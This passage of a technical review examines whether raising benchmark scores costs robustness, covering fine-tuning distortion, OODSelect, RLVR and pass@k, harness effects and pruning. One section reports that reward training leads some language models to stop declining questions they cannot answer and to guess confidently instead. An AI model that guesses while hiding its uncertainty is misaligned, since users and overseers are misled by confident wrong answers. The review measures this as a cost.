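Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images are not like this. In the image collections they measured, pictures of different classes were further apart than twice the largest change allowed to the attacker. A classifier could therefore, in principle, correctly label every picture and every altered version of it. They attributed the trade-off that developers see in practice to the training methods, and got better results by combining those methods with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

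Their reply shows that the data don't force a trade-off, but a developer still has to find the ideal classifier from a limited number of images. The dispute also matters little for ordinary changes in conditions, because Taori and colleagues found almost no relation between robustness to altered images and robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

### Fine-tuning that distorts what a model knew

Developers commonly adapt a pretrained model to their task by linear probing, which trains only a new last layer, or by full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on in-distribution data (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy on shifted data (59% versus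 66%).

They trace the loss to the new last layer, which usually starts from random values. While that layer is still wrong, training also changes the features beneath it, but only for the kinds of input in the training data. Features for other inputs stay as they were, so the finished last layer doesn't fit them.

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has already found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new last layer starts at v = 0. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, and the model is right for every input. Full fine-tuning in very small steps raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model is now perfect on the training data, but b₂ is still 1, so the model gives x₂ a weight of 0.79 instead of 1.

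The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train in two steps. If linear probing first sets v to 1, full fine-tuning has no error left to correct and leaves the features unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues trained real networks this way, in-distribution accuracy was about 1 point higher than with full fine-tuning alone and shifted accuracy was about 10 points higher, with a similar amount of computing. The 7-point loss therefore came from one training recipe, and a developer could avoid it without lowering the score. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning is another possible remedy.

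Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both measures when the shift was very small, as on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and it could also do better under shift when the pretrained features were poor. Linear probing can also reduce shifted accuracy, as it did slightly, on average, when CLIP's developers used it to adapt the model to ImageNet. With good features and a large shift, full fine-tuning did not match linear probing's shifted accuracy at any point in training, so stopping early is not a reliable fix.

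### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line is more a result of the benchmarks used than a sign, as many researchers thought, that spurious features rarely matter in practice. A benchmark can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if that reliance lowers accuracy on the shifted data. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one sufficient condition is that the link between the feature and the answer is reversed or much noisier in the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes this reliance. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line.

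In the treatment example, the error at the similar hospital keeps falling as the model relies more on treatment, so a benchmark built from the training hospital and the similar one would show accuracy on the line. That benchmark would rank the model with a weight of 0.8 first, even though that model has the highest error of the five at the different hospital.

A benchmark on which scores on the original and shifted data rise together is still useful, except as a test of whether a model avoids spurious features. If a hospital expects conditions like those in the shifted data, it can reasonably choose the model with the highest score. Preferring benchmarks without this pattern, as recommended, means selecting datasets because higher scores don't help on them, so the resulting collection can't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural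 interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between cue and answer. Such events at least aren't the product of a search for failures.

### Failures inside a good average

Accuracy on a shifted test set can also rise with in-distribution accuracy overall while falling on part of the set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a method called OODSelect to look for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. The method then searched for the subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy. To check the result, they measured the correlation again on models that the search had not used.

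The table gives the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3. On all seven full sets the correlation was positive.

| Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a falling pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with or without a finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
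| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation for the X-rays was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Both can be true because a large gain on the remaining images can outweigh a small loss on the subset. The subset is 77% of the images, so a model that loses 1 point of accuracy on it still improves overall if it gains about 3.4 points on the other 23%.

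A search over so many subsets might find something by chance, but random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just collecting hard images. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used different families of network.

It is much less clear what the subsets have in common. The X-ray subset had a somewhat higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%), and the shares of sex and race also differed. For the photographs, the team asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, and the descriptions were inconsistent. Without a recognisable cue, a falling pattern does not prove that there is a spurious feature. The pattern could also appear if hospitals label the same X-ray differently, because a model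 that had learned the first hospital's rules better would disagree more often with the second's. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also softened their conclusion. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that the rising pattern is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the published abstract that it "can be" one.

The falling pattern also didn't appear in models that match images with text and were used without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues don't consider this evidence of robustness, because the in-distribution and shifted images were either both unfamiliar to these models or both in their training data. The evidence for hidden falling subsets comes from models trained on one source and tested on another.

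### Looking for a fall in one's own models

A developer doesn't need to train thousands of models to check whether robustness falls as benchmark scores rise. For the tumour detector, the hospital would train with at least five seeds and save a checkpoint after every pass through the data, including those with lower scores. It would test them all on labelled slides from the new hospital and draw a separate curve for each run. Before testing, it would choose an earlier checkpoint to compare with the last one. If there were no real trend, the last checkpoint would do worse in all five runs only about once in 32 tries. But all five runs share the same test slides, so the result may be peculiar to those slides, and a second batch is worth the expense.

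Checkpoints from one training method may all have the same weakness, as fully fine-tuned models did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, so the hospital should include at least one other method, such as linear probing followed by fine-tuning. After it picks a checkpoint for its accuracy at the new hospital, it should estimate that accuracy again on slides it did not use to make the choice, because the best score among fifty checkpoints is partly due to luck.

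The same curves are worth drawing for subsets. Searching for the worst subset, as OODSelect does, takes hundreds of models, but a hospital can name likely weak spots beforehand, such as patients already under treatment, slides from one scanner, or a rare type of tumour. Measuring accuracy on these subsets takes more labels than measuring the average. With 50 slides in a subset and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, too wide to detect a 3-point fall like the one in the two invented runs.

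## Checking what benchmark-directed training does to language models

Developers can train a language model towards a benchmark by choosing training text that suits the test, or by rewarding the model for answers that a program marks as correct, much as the benchmark will. There is little evidence that choosing text to suit the test harms language models' performance outside it. Rewarding correct answers often makes a model's answers less varied, but that is different from making them less accurate when conditions change.

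### Choosing the training text

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that data chosen to suit benchmarks raises narrow scores while limiting what a model learns more broadly. They trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) from scratch four times, each time on about 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments). The baseline used varied text without duplicates. A control run used the same text but kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, high throughout instead of lowering it. For the third model, the team replaced the first half of the data with a random tenth of that half, repeated ten times. For the fourth, another language model rewrote the first half in simpler, more common words and turned program code into JavaScript. These two models trained on the baseline's data in the second half, so the team could see whether any damage lasted.

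Zou and colleagues then examined the models' parameters. A network stores most of these in tables of numbers called weight matrices. The paper's percentages are consistent with 224 matrices, seven in each of 32 layers. Each matrix amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. If λ measures this amplification, the number of patterns with a large λ typically falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Earlier work associates an α between 2 and 6 with a well-trained matrix. The table gives the share of matrices in that range.

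| Training data | After 20,000 steps | After 40,000 steps | At the end (72,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied text (baseline) | 81.7% | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| Same text, high learning rate | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Repeated text, then varied text | 79.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Simplified text, then varied text | 77.2% | 78.1% | 77.2% |

The paper concludes from this that a model largely recovers from repeated text but not from simplified text. The final gap between the baseline and the simplified-text model is 1.4 points, or 3 matrices out of 224. Chance alone might produce such a gap, since the baseline's share fell by 3.1 points between step 20,000 and the end, and Zou and colleagues report no repeat runs. Changing the learning rate but not the data moved the share by 17 points, so a low share is not a specific sign of narrow data. The simplified-text model also had irregular values of α in its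 deeper layers, which is better evidence that the data affected the model but doesn't show that the effect matters.

Even a large gap would be weak evidence about generalisation, because the paper gives no task scores for the four models. Without them, readers can't tell whether repeated or simplified text raised any benchmark score or lowered performance elsewhere. Neither condition closely resembles training for a test, either. The repeated tenth of the data was a random sample, and the rewriting instructions left exercises unchanged, although exercises are probably the part most like benchmark questions.

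A separate experiment in the paper does have task scores, and they moved in the opposite direction to the parameters. The team removed repeated prompts from the training data of a model that handles both images and text. The share of matrices in the favoured range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, but average scores rose in four of five groups of tasks. (The largest rise, 10.8 points on business language tasks, came almost entirely from one keyword test.)

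Zou and colleagues also compared published models built on the same base model. AndesVL, which does poorly on reasoning tests, had changed little from that base. The researchers suggest that shallow changes are associated with narrow ability. But InternVL3.5 had changed just as little and beat the heavily altered Qwen3-VL by 54.4 to 51.6 on MathVision, a test of math problems with pictures.

The paper's claim may still be right. Running its four models on benchmark questions and on changed versions of those questions would test it directly. For now, the CLIP experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is a clearer case of data selection reducing robustness. Training only on photographs left the model much worse at recognising drawings.

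### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a training set. A program compares the final answers with a key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives each solution a reward r of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the adjustment for solution i depends on its advantage, computed over all the solutions to the same problem:

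$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

A benchmark score usually counts one attempt per problem. To find out what a model can do with more attempts, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

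$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and its pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and a model solves each of them 30% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

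The trained model is better for someone who takes the first answer, but the original is better for someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a right answer, because it will almost certainly solve both problems in that many tries.

### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families before and after RLVR, mainly on mathematics but also on programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before RLVR than after it. Six versions of the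 training algorithm gave similar results.

The base models, meaning the models before RLVR, already gave some probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models produce existing solutions more reliably but does not teach them new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

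A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4, but these are too few problems to support a firm conclusion. The programming results are more convincing, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

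Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, counting only final answers overstates what the base model can do. A stricter measure also requires a valid chain of reasoning. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that gains from RLVR are often larger by this measure, at least where the training also rewarded the reasoning.

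Others accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's most common solutions even more dominant. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This fits premise 3, because a small gain in pass@1 came with a larger loss in pass@256. It also suggests a remedy, since stopping after the 5th pass would have avoided that loss while giving up only 0.4 points of pass@1.

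During the same training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems it had not yet solved, using a version of RLVR that penalises wrong answers even when every answer is wrong. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Chance is a less likely explanation for this rise, because pass@256 is averaged across problems.

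*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, RLVR barely changed the features a model had already learned, and performance improved most on easy problems. Training on hard problems could let the model solve new problems, but the model then forgot how to solve some easy ones. In heavily trained subjects, this forgetting hid the gain. On tasks unlike the training problems, the model forgot little, and pass@k could rise.

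Pass@1 can rise without a loss in pass@k when k is small, although the subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the more sweeping claim that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary GRPO. Its average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.9% to 24.8%, and its pass@8 rose from 44.2% to 45.4%. Eight attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

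### How correct methods disappear

The reward is the same for every correct method, so at the mathematical optimum of the usual training objective, two correct solutions have the same relative probability as in the base model. Li, Galhotra and Cardie attribute the loss of variety to small samples. If a model uses two correct methods equally often, eight attempts will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. The method that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement, so it is more likely to dominate the next round too.

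They simulated this process with 300 possible answers, including two groups that represented two correct methods. In some runs the methods started equal, and in others one had a head start. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the methods became so rare within 1,000 steps that it would appear less than once per round on average. Only 2.6% of those methods recovered in the next 200 steps, because a method that doesn't appear can't be rewarded.

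Many versions of RLVR penalize the trained model for moving away from the base model, but the usual penalty, reverse KL divergence, does little to protect a rare method. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with alternatives such as forward KL divergence. If a solution has probability a in the base model and b in the trained one, reverse KL is the sum of b ln(b/a) over all solutions, and forward KL is the sum of a ln(a/b). The table applies both to a base model that uses each of two methods half the time.

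| Share of the second method after training | Usual penalty | Alternative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The usual penalty weights each method by how often the trained model uses it, so a method the model has almost stopped using adds little to it. In this example, the penalty cannot exceed 0.69. The alternative weights each method by how often the base model used it, and grows without limit as the trained model's use of any one of them approaches zero.

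In Li, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models trained in the usual ways still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The new method applied its penalty only to problems that the base model nearly always solved, and let the model explore freely on the rest. It beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k for mathematics and database queries. But when Li, Galhotra and Cardie tried the method on their 0.5-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than GRPO on both measures.

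Their method stores varied correct solutions from the base model and trains on a stored solution only if the model has become less likely to produce it. Average pass@1 was 24.9%, against 24.8% for GRPO, and pass@8 was 46.9% against 45.4%. Most of the difference in pass@8 comes from three problems in a 40-problem test, so it may not appear on larger tests. Building the store took 960,000 attempts before training began, 128 for each of 7,500 training problems.

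*DyJR* (2026) describes a training method that keeps correct solutions from the last eight training steps and discourages the model from abandoning them. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8% for GRPO, in about the same training time. Both figures are averages of three runs. Keeping solutions from the last 64 steps gave only 30.9%. In this case, preserving alternatives raised the benchmark score, which is evidence against premise 3.

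Rewarding randomness or difference for its own sake is less effective. In the *DyJR* experiments, a general reward for randomness gave 29.7%, no better than GRPO. In Li, Galhotra and Cardie's tests, one method that rewarded diversity cut the small model's average pass@1 to 5.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests this is because a model benefits from settling on a good method for easy problems and needs variety only for problems at the edge of its ability.

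### Unequal attempts and confident guesses

A published gain can look larger than it is if the trained model had more attempts than the model it beat. Tu and colleagues remeasured seven trained models under common settings, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. Of 14 published scores, eight were higher than the new measurements and six were lower. The largest difference was for the 1.5-billion-parameter model Open-RS3, whose score on the 2024 AIME fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. That test has only 30 problems, and random choices and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The comparison shows how uncertain published scores are, but it can't establish how much of RLVR's gain is real because it compares each trained model with its own published score and not with its base model.

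RLVR can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. If a wrong answer and a refusal both receive zero reward, guessing can only raise the model's expected reward. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions before and after reasoning training. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on questions both versions attempted | Calibration error |
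|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The trained Qwen model attempted almost every question but was no more accurate on those that both versions attempted. This is a practical loss of redundancy, because a company can pass an unanswered question to a person but may not notice a confident wrong answer. Fine-tuning can have this effect as well as reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers left only 76 questions unattempted. Training does not always make a model's confidence less reliable, however. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3.

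### Variety of answers and robustness under shift

A fall in pass@k means a model can solve fewer of a benchmark's problems when it has many attempts at each. It does not show that changing the problems or the conditions will reduce the model's accuracy more than it did before. A model's pass@256 could fall on a set of competition problems while its performance on reworded problems or in another subject stays the same.

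Using a variety of methods would help if a change disables one but leaves another working. Suppose one model solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by running a program the other half, while a second model always runs a program. If both methods always work, both models score 100%. On a system that can't run programs, the first model drops to 50% and the second to zero. With ten attempts and a way to recognise a right answer, the first model's score rises to 99.9%. But having two methods doesn't help if the change is a misleading phrase in the question that disrupts both.

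In ordinary use, varied answers are also less useful when the user has no ready way to recognise the right one. A programmer with good tests can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that passes, but someone who gets ten different answers to a legal question still has to work out which one to trust.

The evidence from unfamiliar tasks is mixed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found little forgetting on such tasks, so the loss of pass@k was worst where training had been heaviest. But Li, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with the usual penalty did even worse than other trained models on tasks outside their training domain. To learn whether RLVR has made a particular model brittle, a tester would have to give the base and trained versions the same number of attempts on familiar and changed problems, then compare their effective robustness.

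### Gains beyond the training problems

In mathematics, RLVR mostly raises scores on tests outside the training set, whereas scores should stay flat or fall if it only fitted models to their training problems. In the *DyJR* experiments, ordinary GRPO training on 14,000 problems improved a 4-billion-parameter model on all six test sets, including the 2025 AIME (from 8.2% to 19.1%) and Minerva (from 29.0% to 45.2%). With one attempt per problem, Li, Galhotra and Cardie's smallest model also improved on all six of their tests. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on five and dropped by two problems out of 40 on the sixth. The rise on the 2025 AIME is especially useful evidence because Tu and colleagues found signs that several Qwen models had memorised older mathematics tests, but almost none that they had memorised this one.

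The benefits of RLVR transfer less evenly to other subjects. Tu and colleagues summarise work by Cheng and colleagues in which the benefits spread more widely across mathematics, programming and science, while performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved when training included those tasks. They also cite a study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in which much longer training produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not find, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. On instruction following, Tu and colleagues report that models overfit to the few kinds of checkable instruction used in training and struggle with 58 new kinds, though RLVR can also improve performance on new kinds.

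Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others. *Benchmark Shadows* reports results for Qwen3-VL and AndesVL on 19 benchmarks. Qwen3-VL is ahead on 14, and AndesVL's largest lead on the other five is 3.2 points. That would be surprising if each score mainly reflected practice for one test. Yet the two models are almost level on reading documents, while AndesVL is 44 points behind on DynaMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. A buyer who tested them only on documents would miss that difference. Developers can also train for many popular benchmarks at once, and higher scores across the usual set are not evidence against that.

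### The same model under different test conditions

A language model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can still see (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

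Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. The higher score is relevant to customers who can use OpenAI's features, while the lower one is a more cautious guide for customers whose software lacks them. The difference would count as brittleness only if losing those features were a small or ordinary change for the customer. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, although it may still suit some models more than others.

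Such differences also appear on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The company that runs a model can affect its score even more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced differences between providers to faults including truncated answers and settings that never reached the model.

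A developer can mistake a better harness for better training, or a fault at the provider for a brittle model. To tell these causes apart, the developer can run the versions from before and after training through the same provider and harness, then repeat the comparison with two other harnesses. If the trained version leads by 8 points with the harness used in training but by only 1 point with the others, most of its gain depends on that harness.

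## Checking what pruning and other compression remove

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. If its benchmark score hardly changes, they can test whether the removed capacity, which seems spare on that benchmark, is useful elsewhere. This does not test the effects of pursuing higher scores, because compression aims to keep the same score at a lower cost.

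Pruning sets some of a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. It can remove individual weights or whole layers. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

Compression methods differ a lot in how much they save. In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Quantisation to 4 bits cut its size from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Pruning half of its individual weights left its size unchanged and raised its speed by only 2%, because ordinary software still stores and multiplies the zeros that replace them.

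### What pruned image networks get wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, because training runs differ by chance. They removed the smallest weights step by step during training. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also found the label that each group of 30 networks most often gave each image, and counted the images for which compression changed that label.

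| Version | Accuracy | Classes that changed unlike the average | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

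The smallest numbers in the table mean little. At the 5% significance level that the researchers used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to be affected by chance alone. Storing weights in 16 bits barely alters a network, yet 2,019 images got a new label, so roughly that many changes may be ordinary variation between groups of networks. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are well above both figures. The losses were also concentrated, with the classes that did worse than average losing far more than the others gained. Quantisation did less damage for a similar saving. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of the usual 32 saves three quarters of the space, about what pruning 70% to 75% of them could save at best.

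To learn what the affected images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images (40% of the others), and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label (9% of the others). Some of the damage is therefore harmless, because a network loses nothing useful when it stops reproducing a wrong label. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so these images are more atypical than rare. The evidence about rarity comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where uncommon attributes were overrepresented among the affected images.

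Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to changed conditions. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 76.7% to 72.6%, a relative drop of 5%. The relative drop was 8% on images with altered brightness and 40% on images with grainy noise. An unpruned network that scored 72.6% on ordinary images would probably also do worse on noisy ones than a network that scored 76.7%, so pruning itself may not account for the whole difference.

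### Pruning without losing robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods. They took five networks of different sizes, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights by six methods, and trained them on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to the test images. Two traditional methods, including the one Hooker and colleagues used, again made the networks less robust.

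The other four methods did not. They build on the idea that a large network contains a small one, called a lottery ticket, that would do well by itself. One method trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and trains again. Networks pruned by this method or a close variant were about as accurate as the originals, or slightly more accurate, on both ordinary and corrupted images. The last two methods never adjust the random starting weights and only choose which ones to delete. They improved accuracy on corrupted images more, but sometimes slightly reduced it on ordinary ones.

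A finished network can therefore lose most of its weights and still handle corrupted images, but the developer needs to start with a large one. When Diffenderfer and colleagues deleted most of a network's random starting weights, the result was more robust if the starting network had been larger. The spare capacity helped them find a good small network.

These results do not rule out losses on rare examples, because the tests measured average accuracy. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, with only ten classes. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning affected at most two of them, even with 90% of the weights removed. Taori and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts.

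### The law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives a reason to expect that small models will be fragile. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. A model with a low L is smooth, so a small alteration to an image can't change its answer much. If a model with p parameters closely fits n noisy examples, each consisting of d numbers, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

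$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Simply fitting n examples takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L around 1, takes about n times d.

The proof works by counting the functions a model can represent. Suppose the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match both kinds of label. A single function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can represent about $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting. This rearranges to the formula above.

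The MNIST set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million.

| Parameters | Lowest possible L, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

Pruning 90% of a model's weights raises this minimum sensitivity by a factor of about 3.2. But the pruned model may be no more sensitive than the original, because the original may already have been well above the minimum. The theorem is therefore consistent with the robust pruned networks that Diffenderfer and colleagues found.

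Having enough parameters doesn't make a model robust either. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are sufficient for a smooth fit by constructing a function with a smooth bump at each training example. That function returns zero for any image that isn't close to a training image, so it would be useless on new digits. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which drops one of the original assumptions, also describes large size as necessary but not sufficient.

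The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so a developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before that point. It also assumes that the parameters are of limited size and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. Distilling from a larger teacher does not get around the theorem, since it improves the bound only by a logarithmic factor. The theorem is about the worst small change to an input, but a new hospital's slides may differ from the old ones in ways that have little to do with L.

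The formula is harder to apply to real images because neighbouring pixels are related, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST and estimate that about 1 to 10 million parameters are required. In earlier experiments with networks trained to resist altered digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between their estimate and these results "highly speculative".

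### Compressed language models

Compressed language models often keep their scores on multiple-choice exams while losing other abilities. The table gives some of von Rad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPTQ is a 4-bit quantisation method. Wanda is a pruning method, used here to remove half of the individual weights. Minitron-Width is a distilled model, made by narrowing the original network's layers and then training the narrower network to imitate the original.

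| Test | Original | GPTQ | Wanda | Minitron-Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, multiple choice (MMLU) | 61.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% | 58.0% |
| Similar questions in 14 languages | 56.0% | 49.3% | 40.7% | 42.5% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 76.8% | 71.6% | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 30.2% | 19.8% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 28.3% | 25.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

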